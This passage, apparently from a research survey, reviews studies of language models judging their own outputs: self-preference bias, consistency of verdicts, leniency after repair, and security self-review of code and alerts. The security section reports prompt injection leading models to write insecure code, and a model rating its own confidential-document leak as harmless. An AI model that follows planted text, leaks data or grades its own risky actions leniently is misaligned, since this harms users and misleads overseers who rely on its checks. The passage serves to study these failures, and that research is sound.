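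All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Comparing the judges' bias by these numbers is unfair, because an answer already near the top has little room to rise. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97.

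Comparing judges on the same answer controls for answer quality but not for the judges' differing tastes. A model that favours detailed safety warnings will probably write them and also reward them in other models' answers. The test counts the resulting higher scores for its own answers as self-preference, even though they don't depend on who wrote the answers. The test also cannot show whether the model or the other seven judges were right, because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete.

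The researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the model names visible. The bias was 1.15 places with names and 1.24 without them, so hiding the names did not reduce it. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or the kind of evidence they used.

### True and false author labels

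In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. Each model chose a set of 20, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Their choices still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

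Without author labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than others' sets. Quality explained much of this difference. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own sets 1.09 points above the others, but nearly all the other judges also rated them highly. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points when the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied.

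The researchers next took sets that the judge had scored about equally without labels and labelled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The average score was about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges raised the scores of "own" work and lowered those of "other" work. GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of "other" work, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of "own" work.

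In a smaller experiment with research proposals, the effect of the "own" label depended on what the judge was scoring. The label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

The medical study found no such increase when it revealed which model wrote each answer, but the labels differed. Ansari and colleagues showed the judge a list of model names, which identifies its own work only if it knows its own name, while Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own. The medical judges also read full answers, which may have revealed enough about authorship without a label. Leaving authorship out of a judging prompt is a sensible precaution, especially as models can also be lenient towards their own actions, but it will not remove a preference that comes from the text.

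### Model families and familiar text

If style or familiarity causes some of the preference, judges should also favour models that write like them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. For each of 194 prompts, judges from all four families compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge scored its own outputs.

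Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing how often a model family's answers won with a judge from that family and with other judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with a Yi judge and 42.1% with the other judges, a bias of 7.6 points. The bias was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. A simpler measure, how much more support a judge gives its own family than the other families, showed a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. Those results mostly reflected quality, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

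The researchers also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probabilities the judge assigned to the answer's tokens. The typical probability per token was about 50% for text from the judge's own family and 25% for text from other families. Judges tended to prefer the more predictable answer. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

This does not prove that predictability causes the preference. An answer may be predictable to a judge because it follows a method that the judge rates highly. The method would then explain both the answer's high probability and the favourable verdict. A stronger experiment would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

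### When the bias cancels in self-ranking

These experiments compare work by different authors, but in self-ranking every candidate comes from the same model. To see what happens to the bias, suppose the judge gives candidate *i* a score of *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the score it would give the same work by another author and *b*ᵢ is a bonus for its own work. Candidate *i* then ranks above candidate *j* when

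*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ > *b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ.

If every candidate gets the same bonus, the right side is zero and the order depends only on *q*, unless the bonus pushes several scores up to the maximum and creates ties. In the meeting-room example, suppose that without a bonus the judge would give the four correct functions an 8 and the nine functions with the shared mistake a 7. A one-point bonus raises these scores to 9 and 8, so a correct function still comes first. Similarly, putting an "own work" label on every candidate doesn't change the order if it raises all the scores equally and creates no such ties.

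The bonus does matter when the system accepts any function that scores 8 or more, because the nine faulty functions reach that score only with the bonus. Accepting more faulty answers reduces the verifier gain, which was 26.7 points in the earlier example of a model that is right 40% of the time. If a bonus raises the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 95% for correct answers and from 30% to 50% for wrong ones, the gain drops to 15.9 points.

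A developer who knew the size of the bonus could fix this by raising the threshold, but a test based on rankings may not measure that size accurately. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra may score all answers strictly. A developer who saw only its rankings might raise a threshold that its low scores already made hard to reach.

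An equal bonus also distorts comparisons with work the model didn't produce. If a colleague's correct function gets a 7.5, it should beat the model's faulty function, which deserves a 7. With the bonus, the faulty function gets an 8 and wins. The same can happen when a system pools candidates from several models and one of those models picks the winner.

The order within the model's own pool changes when some candidates get a larger bonus than others. The family experiment suggests one way this could happen: a judge that prefers predictable text may give more credit to the candidates most typical of the model. In the meeting-room pool, suppose the common, faulty approach gets a bonus of 2 points and the less common, correct one gets 0.5. The faulty functions then score 9 and the correct ones 8.5. Repeating the judging does not help, because the bonus is the same in every call. Comparing the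 functions in pairs helps only if it makes the judge notice the mistake and widens the gap in *q*.

A preference for typical candidates pushes the judge towards the same answers as a majority vote. This helps when the model's usual answer is right. It does the most harm when correct answers are rare, which is also when a judge could improve most on a vote. Ji and colleagues found that DeepSeek ranked correct answers worse than chance on questions where correct answers were rare, which fits this explanation. But the pattern remained when another model ranked DeepSeek's answers, so it does not require a judge to favour its own work.

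None of these studies measured the effect among candidates from a single model. It may be smaller there, since samples from one model probably differ less in predictability than answers from different model families. Researchers could test for it by checking whether a judge's ranking errors favour the candidates it assigns the highest probability.

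## Tests of whether a model's judgements are consistent

A consistency test compares a model's judgements only with one another. Unlike most of the experiments so far, it doesn't require an answer key or another author's work, so developers can run it even on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but two that agree may also both be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

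### Four measurements

The simplest test is to repeat a judging call unchanged. If a judge prefers meeting-room function A to function B in nine calls out of ten, a system that makes only one call will get the opposite verdict a tenth of the time.

Swapping the order of the candidates can expose a different fault. A judge may pick whichever function comes first, and repeating the same call won't reveal this because the verdict stays the same. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. Position bias is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. A judge can have a high flip rate and no position bias. For example, if it picks whichever function comes first on 20 of 100 pairs and whichever comes second on another 20, its flip rate is 40%, but its position bias is zero because the two kinds of error cancel out.

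A cycle occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking fits all three verdicts. Pointwise scores cannot form cycles, but pairwise verdicts can. Suppose A is the best function and C the worst, and the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A and C is wrong, or if only that comparison is right. The probability is

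p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p),

which is also the variance of a single verdict. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of such triples, but so does a judge that is wrong 90% of the time. Having few cycles shows that a judge follows some order, which may be the reverse of the right one.

Cycles can also arise without random errors. Suppose a judge ranks three functions A > B > C for speed, B > C > A for clarity and C > A > B for robustness, and in each pair prefers the function that wins on most criteria. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, although the judge is consistent on each criterion. Yang and colleagues' method for reducing self-preference takes a majority over five criteria, so it could produce such cycles. A tournament like V1 returns a winner anyway, so the user does not see the cycle.

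Generator–evaluator consistency is how often a model, acting as judge, agrees that its own output has the property the prompt asked for. For example, a developer might ask a model to write a function that lets back-to-back meetings share a room, then ask it in a new call whether the function does so. If the model makes the same mistake in both calls, it will approve a faulty function and still count as consistent.

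### Repeated calls and swapped order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges of other models' answers, and had 16 of them judge the same pairs repeatedly, with the answers in both orders. On a scale where 1 means that a judge always repeats its verdicts, the average was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of general requests with human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better. The study did not count cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

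Answer order generally affected verdicts more on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, where the median flip rate was 17%, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest judges, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Chen and colleagues counted changed verdicts as ties in their self-preference experiments. Doing the same here would leave 38% of the JudgeBench pairs undecided with GPT-4o-mini.

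The judge that repeated itself most reliably also had the largest position bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repetition, but the first position's share of wins was 19.2 percentage points away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and had a bias of 12.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.2 points.

The repetition scores are high partly because Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero. They cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature one. They also switched off the models' reasoning, so their figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

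*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) shows a similar contrast in grading. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 15 of 23 students the same total in all five runs, while GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least one, did so for only three. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap. A low temperature is not always an advantage, because averaging several calls can remove only the errors that vary between them.

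### Repeated reviews of the same paper

Reviewing research papers is a demanding test of consistency because the judge must score a long text without an answer key. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study in which AI models reviewed 200 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. The figure was in the low thirties for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

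Giving a paper the same score in all ten runs is a strict standard. A model that gave every paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently in each run, would meet it for only about 57% of papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared two reviews of each paper instead of ten, and Anthropic's Sonnet changed its rating in 6% of cases. Neither figure alone shows which model is more consistent.

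Agreement is also easier when a judge uses only a few scores. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), twenty models reviewed ICLR submissions and gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in four runs, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra never passed a submission on both of the first two requirements, so its verdict on that combination never varied. Claude was slightly more consistent on the individual items in the grading scheme.

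A model whose judgements are consistent from run to run can still judge differently after its developer updates it. Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 differed by 44 percentage points in the share of 57 papers they would accept. Their estimates of how each paper ranked were much closer, with a correlation of 0.73. An update may therefore have little effect on a system that picks the best of several candidates but a large effect on one that accepts everything above a fixed score.

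Averaging repeated reviews reduces the noise in a model's scores but does not correct scores that are too high for the acceptance threshold. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), averaging two ratings per paper instead of using one raised the correlation with the reference judgements from 0.396 to 0.460. But when the researchers counted every score of 6 or more as an acceptance, agreement with the reference decisions stayed barely above chance, however many ratings they averaged.

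Human reviewing is also inconsistent. *APRES* (2026) cites two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees disagreed on 23% and 25.9% of papers. It found that a model's repeated reviews disagreed less. However, the committees consisted of different people, so two different models would be a fairer comparison than one model run twice.

### Agreement between writing and judging

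Repeating a review tests only how consistently a model judges. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, apply an idea the same way when they write and when they judge. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. For each question, the model named a concept that the question relied on, such as Bayes' rule. It then wrote an output to a specification involving that concept and, in a new call, checked whether the output met the specification. The study covers 491 concepts and 3,951 tests.

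There are twelve kinds of test. In some, the model changes a multiple-choice question and then answers it. In others, it gives an answer with sound, faulty or incomplete reasoning, or lists examples and properties of a concept.

A judge that guesses will agree with its earlier output more often when there are two possible replies than when there are five. The researchers therefore correct each agreement rate C for the rate p expected from guessing:

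corrected agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p).

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. If a model agrees 70% of the time, its corrected score is 0.4 on a yes-or-no test and 0.625 on a test with five options. The averages over the ten models vary widely between tests:

| What the model wrote before judging it | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|
| False attributes of the concept | 0.91 |
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
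| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 0.79 |
| An invalid example of the concept | 0.67 |
| A right answer with correct reasoning | 0.66 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | −0.08 |

Models also differ on the same test. For invalid examples, GPT-5 scored 0.91 and Mistral Large scored −0.44, so Mistral Large agreed with its earlier output less often than it would have by guessing. Smaller differences are weak evidence, because each model took each kind of test only about 33 times on average.

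In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that the right answer is a new option, "none of the above". For example, if the question asks which of 4, 6, 7 and 9 is prime, the model could replace the 7 with an 8 and add the new option. The model then answers its own question in a separate call, and it is inconsistent if it picks a number such as 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a corrected score of 0.71 on this test, and GPT-5.2 had only 0.13. Assuming the rewritten questions have five options, this means GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about 30% of the time.

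A failure on this test does not show which step went wrong. The model may have left a correct option in the question, in which case rejecting "none of the above" was right, or it may have written the question properly and then answered it wrongly. Either way, a system that relied on the second call to check the first would get a misleading result.

Most of the disagreement was not random. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs gave the most common outcome. High agreement, however, may reflect a tendency to say yes. A model that approves everything it reads will be fully consistent on any test where the expected reply is "yes", and the correction for guessing does not remove this advantage. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they cannot yet separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

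### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models also reproduced more mistakes in a clinical test, which they call the consistency dilemma. Consistency still seems desirable in a model that checks its own work, because an inconsistent model may reject a sound answer by a standard it did not apply when writing it.

The clinical test uses a collection of language model mistakes confirmed by physicians. For each model and medical concept, the researchers calculated how often the model repeated the known mistakes. They compared these rates with the model's consistency on the same concept, adjusting for its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Across 440 combinations of model and concept, the coefficient for consistency was 1.116. By this estimate, a 0.1 increase in corrected agreement multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.12,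 so a model that repeated 30% of the mistakes would repeat about 32%.

The 440 combinations come from only ten models, and the result depends almost entirely on differences between them. When the analysis compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). A developer therefore cannot use a model's consistency scores to find the medical topics on which it is least reliable.

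The comparison between models is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.036 suggests. That value accounts for correlation among results from the same model, but it matches one calculated from a normal distribution, which tends to overstate significance with only ten models. A common correction, using a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, gives about 0.07 for the same estimate.

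The study also does not show that consistency causes mistakes, because models that approve too readily may both score well on the consistency tests and accept incomplete medical advice. The link between consistency and mistakes weakened substantially when the researchers left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. They note that such answers resemble a common mistake in deciding how urgently a patient needs care, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a safety warning. The link may therefore arise partly because that test measures something close to the clinical mistakes.

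The data fit the conclusion that a model can misunderstand back-to-back meetings and still be just as consistent as one that understands them, so consistency can't be used to distinguish the two. It would be a mistake to choose the less consistent of two models on this evidence.

### Leniency after an earlier repair

A judge's verdict can also depend on what it did earlier in the same conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked three open models to look for errors in step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some conversations, the model had already checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it. In the control conversations, it had done an unrelated task of similar length. The solution to check and the instructions were the same in both cases.

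The researchers measured false alarms, in which the model reports an error in a correct solution. (A false positive, as used above, is the opposite mistake, in which the judge accepts a wrong answer.) The earlier check and repair lowered the false alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points for all three models with each of five wordings of the instructions. The models had become less likely to report errors of any kind, but not noticeably better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

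The models had not written the solutions they checked, so this is not favouritism towards their own answers. Labelling the earlier check and repair as another model's work also made little difference to two of the three models. In most of those two models' earlier conversations, the check had found nothing wrong. But for the third model, Ministral-3-14B, the false alarm rate fell by a further 4 to 6 points when the model had found and fixed a real error.

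Leniency improved Ministral's judgements by one measure. Without an earlier conversation, the model wrongly flagged 69.1% of correct solutions. One of the researchers read 50 of these false alarms and found that 41 were simply wrong. After a repair, the false alarm rate fell to 62.6%, while the share of wrong solutions it caught fell only from 96.9% to 95.7%.

In a loop that retries until the judge accepts an answer, the main benefit is fewer attempts. Ministral accepted 30.9% of correct solutions and 3.1% of wrong ones before the change, and 37.4% and 4.3% after it. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the average number of attempts would drop from 7.0 to 5.7, while the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall slightly, from 86.9% to 85.3%.

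The shift also appeared when the study's two Qwen models reasoned before judging. Their false alarm rates were then only about 6%, and an earlier check and repair lowered them by a little over one point. But not every model shifted this way. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because their false alarm rates hardly changed when the instructions did, and one of these became slightly stricter after a repair. Starting each judging call in a new conversation avoids the problem.

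### Variation in the final output

None of these studies measured whether self-ranking makes the final output vary less between runs or between wordings of a prompt, but they show how much the answers vary without it. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) asked five small models, one of them closed, the same health questions ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 76% to 99% of the answers were worded differently. The answers scored 0.94 to 0.97 on average on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, although this measure tends to give high scores even to texts that have little in common.

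Rewording a prompt does not necessarily cause more variation than running it again. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared answers to 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. On 13 of them, GPT-5's answers to different wordings were more alike than its repeated answers to one wording. Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference. The rewordings were designed to get the models to reason step by step, which may have made the answers more uniform.

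Whether selection reduces variation depends on which answers it favours. Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the model is right 90% of the time. Two independent attempts then agree 82% of the time. If the model resamples until a judge accepts an answer, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, accuracy rises to 96.4% and agreement between two runs rises to 93.1%.

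If the model is right only 10% of the time, two single attempts again agree 82% of the time, usually on the wrong answer. The same judge raises accuracy to 25%, but two runs then agree only 62.5% of the time, so selection makes the output more accurate but less repeatable. A judge that always favoured the wrong answer, or a majority vote over many samples, would make the output less accurate and more repeatable.

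For longer texts, a fresh pool of candidates will usually produce different wording even if the judge always prefers the same kind of answer. Self-ranking also adds a second prompt, the judge's instructions, whose wording can affect the result. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiments, the effect of an earlier repair on Ministral ranged from 6.3 to 11.5 points across instructions with the same meaning.

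## Security studies of models checking their own work

Insecure code often works, so a reviewer who only checks whether a program does its job will approve one that passes every functional test but lets an attacker read another user's files. Security reviewers also have to balance missed attacks, which can do serious damage, against false alarms, which take up analysts' time.

### Judging an action the model has just taken

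Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model rates an action more favorably when the action appears to be its own. Unlike in tests of self-preference between rival answers, the action stays the same and only its presentation changes, so differences in quality or style cannot explain a change in the rating.

The experiments used three formats. In the neutral one, the user opens a new conversation, shows the model a code patch or a computer action, and asks for a rating from 0 to 10. In the second, the action appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user asks for the rating in a follow-up question. In the third, the model writes the action and rates it in the same reply.

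In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software issues, and each project's tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored a working patch above a broken one in 99% of pairs (counting ties as half). This fell to 92% when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. The drop occurred because ratings rose most for broken patches in these two formats.

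Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% when it rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats. The leniency therefore depends on whether the model wrote the patch and on where the patch appears in the conversation. A developer who tests a self-checking system on stored examples by other authors could miss this leniency and set the approval threshold too low.

Another experiment used prompt injection, in which text planted in the material a model reads leads it to do something unsafe. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted text and written insecure code. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

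Some individual ratings changed drastically. In a simulation with company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after apparently leaking the document itself. Large changes toward stricter ratings also occurred, but were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings with different author labels typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The labels that Chae and colleagues tested had a similarly small effect.

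Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment that influences later judgement, but they did not identify the mechanism. The effect was less consistent for text the models had not written. When the researchers presented other authors' essays as the model's own, three of ten models rated them less harmful on average and seven rated them more harmful.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias. Copying the action and its background into a new conversation, as in the neutral format, was the remedy that worked. V1 and SCORPIO already judge candidates in separate calls, so they should largely avoid this bias. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how strong the bias is in an agent that has been working for hours.

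### Finding flaws in its own code

A model can still miss flaws in its own code when it reviews the code in a new conversation. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models their own programs to review, 89 in total. Each program had a flaw that a mathematical solver had proved by finding an input that triggers it. The models flagged 70 of the programs (79%) as insecure. GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large flagged all of its 17. Six static analysers, which inspect code without running it, together caught only 2 of 90 such programs.

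This shows that a model can often recognise a kind of flaw it also writes. But all the programs were insecure, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100%. The comparison with the analysers is also lopsided, because many of the flaws were arithmetic overflows in memory allocation, which none of the six tools detected. Blain and Noiseux also run the company behind the system that selected the flaws.

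In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of self-ranking. Eleven open models wrote six programs for each of 899 tasks that had both functional and security tests. The researchers then compared ways of choosing a secure program from those that passed the functional tests.

Their method, audit pressure, measures how reluctant a model is to copy out a finished program. The auditing model receives the program twice, once with an instruction to fix security problems and once with an instruction to improve style. It writes nothing. Software reads off the probability the auditor would give each token of the existing program, and computes

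pressure = log(probability under style review) − log(probability under security review).

In one example, a calculator function passes the user's text to `eval`, a Python command that runs text as code. The style reviewer gave the program's next token after `eval` a probability of 51% and the security reviewer gave it less than 1%, so the pressure is at least 3.9. The method adds up the positive values within each statement, uses the highest total as the program's score, and picks the program with the lowest score. It can also detect a missing check, because the security reviewer predicts the check at the point where the program moves on without it.

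The table shows how often each method picked a secure program, counting only pools that contained both secure and insecure working programs:

| Model that wrote the programs | Random choice | Static analysers | The same model as auditor | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56% | 57% | 50% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 50% | 61% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
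| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 54% | 58% | 74% | 77% |
| All eleven models | 53% | 55% | 64% | 74% |

The fixed auditor was larger than most of the models that wrote the code, so its lead may reflect ability more than independence. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which is about the same size, did almost as well on its own programs, trailing by three points, or about four of its 145 pools. Asking the fixed auditor whether each program had a vulnerability, and ranking by the probability of "yes", worked as well as audit pressure. On a smaller sample of 120 pools, GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge picked a secure program in 68%, compared with 77% for audit pressure, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

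A good auditor had few chances to help. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the other samples from the same model at the same temperature were all insecure too. Each program had at most two such samples to compare with, so a larger pool might contain a secure alternative more often. Only 1,305 of the 9,889 combinations of model and task offered a choice between secure and insecure programs. On those, the fixed auditor beat random choice by 21.6 percentage points. That amounts to about 280 more secure programs, or less than 3% of all combinations.

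The scores were much less useful for accepting or rejecting programs across tasks. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 12% of secure programs, audit pressure flagged 32% of the insecure ones, GPT-5.6 Sol 21% and static analysers 18%. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote the program explained only 6%. A single threshold for all tasks does not account for this variation between tasks, which is removed when programs for the same task are compared.

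Newer models write fewer insecure programs, so a reviewer has fewer flaws to find. On 80 of the tasks, 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure. But reasoning before writing code does not prevent such flaws. In *SecReason* (2026), six reasoning models left security flaws in 13.2% to 35.6% of their working programs on the CWEval benchmark.

### Revising code over several rounds

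A model can also try to improve a program instead of choosing among several. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o try to improve ten C and Java programs that tools and experts had found secure. The model revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 versions with no human correction between revisions.

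The researchers found 387 vulnerabilities: 158 with instructions to add features, 124 with instructions to improve efficiency, 67 with general requests for improvement, and 38 with instructions to improve security. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. With instructions to improve security, 27% of the rounds improved it, mostly early ones, but later rounds added subtler flaws. For example, the model replaced standard encryption functions with its own versions.

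The study's counts add up, but two of its other numbers are doubtful. The abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. This increase cannot be relative to the original programs, which had no known vulnerabilities, and the results do not list critical vulnerabilities by round. The reported effect size for the differences between rounds is 0.42, but the sums of squares in the appendix give 1,842.3 / (1,842.3 + 1,286.5), or 0.59.

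The broad result is still plausible, because new features and optimisations add code in which flaws can occur. Nearly three quarters of the vulnerabilities arose under instructions to add features or optimise code, so they are weak evidence about how well GPT-4o checks code for security. The loop also had no step for going back to an earlier version. A judge that chose among all the versions, including the original, could have returned secure code each time.

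Results for revision aimed at security are mixed. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a degradation rate of 28.6% for GPT-4o even with explicit instructions to strengthen security. But *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated self-criticism and revision gave the most secure GPT-4o code of the prompting methods tested. The difference may be due to the starting code, since a first draft often has obvious flaws to fix, while a program that is already secure can only stay secure or get worse.

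### Filtering vulnerability reports

Models also search existing code for vulnerabilities, and then review their own reports to remove mistakes. Two rates describe how well this works. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities or attacks that a system reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it reports. (Security researchers usually call a false alarm a "false positive", a term used differently in the earlier sections.)

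*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) examined 1,232 reports that models had rejected when they reviewed their own findings. Later review judged 680 of them (55%) to be real vulnerabilities and 541 to be false alarms, with 11 uncertain. Many of the correct reports duplicated one that the model had kept, so the models lost fewer vulnerabilities than the 680 rejections suggest. When each vulnerability is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real ones and lost 455, so self-review reduced recall to about 90% of what it had been.

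Combining several verdicts doesn't always make them more informative. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) used four checkers to examine Python functions for security flaws, bugs, slow code and poor style, with Claude Opus 4.5 supplying most of the judgement. The test used 100 vulnerable functions and 102 that developers had fixed. Reporting a function when either the security checker or the bug checker flagged it gave a recall of 82.7%, compared with 65.7% for the security checker alone. A weighted vote over all four checkers lowered recall to 37.7%.

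Rajan presents the 82.7% detection rate as better than a specially trained model's 81.3%. But the false alarm rate was 85.0%, so the system flagged fixed functions slightly more often than vulnerable ones. The weighted vote had a false alarm rate of 35.3% and did only a little better than chance. Changing the voting rule mainly changed how many functions the system flagged. The checkers often could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version when the two differed by a single validation step, and voting cannot help when every checker misses the difference.

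### Repeated checks in alert triage

Analysts in a company's security centre triage a stream of automatic alerts, deciding which to investigate further. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 triage 1,247 alerts from a recorded network, 225 of which came from attacks. For each alert, the model searched the network's records, then either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst.

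The table compares several ways of organising the work. Some of the counts are worked out from the paper's published rates:

| Method | Attacks passed on, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One short investigation | 134 | 1 |
| One longer, step-by-step investigation | 109 | 15 |
| Majority vote over three step-by-step investigations | 103 | 3 |
| Self-review in the same conversation: before → after | 116 → 110 | 8 → 65 |
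| Asking itself checking questions: before → after | 121 → 67 | 16 → 69 |
| Separate judge (AIDA): before → after | 218 → 218 | 43 → 12 |

Compared with a single step-by-step investigation, majority vote removed most of the false alarms but missed six more attacks, because two of three runs now had to treat an alert as an attack. Voting also did little about the most common cause of missed attacks, which was that the model's searches found no records. It can't catch an attack if all three runs search in the wrong place and dismiss the alert. In the single step-by-step investigations, the model dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something.

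Self-review in the same conversation corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of these 95 changes, the model had found no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it had already read. The version with checking questions corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong. Both versions caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than the original decisions.

Tsegai and colleagues' own system, AIDA, also used GPT-4.1 throughout but divided the work between separate contexts. One copy investigated and proposed a decision, another challenged it without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a third acted as judge. The judge changed 31 decisions, correcting a false alarm each time. In one case, the investigating copy flagged a possible attack after seven logins to an email account in three minutes. The judge dismissed the alert because all the logins came from one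 internal address and none had failed, as expected when a mail program reconnects.

AIDA's much higher recall came from better investigation, since the investigating copy had already proposed escalating all 218 attacks. It was instructed not to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's prompts using other alerts from the same network. In a smaller test, adding both the challenger and the judge did not significantly improve on the investigating copy alone, but letting the challenger make the final decision raised more false alarms.

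Whether a model underestimates or overestimates threats depends on the task. GPT-4.1 mostly erred by dismissing attacks, while the models in *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) all tended to give known vulnerabilities too high a priority.

### Why a small false alarm rate can swamp analysts

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test, but they can be far rarer in a working security centre. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks, and AIDA's rates are the same as in the test.

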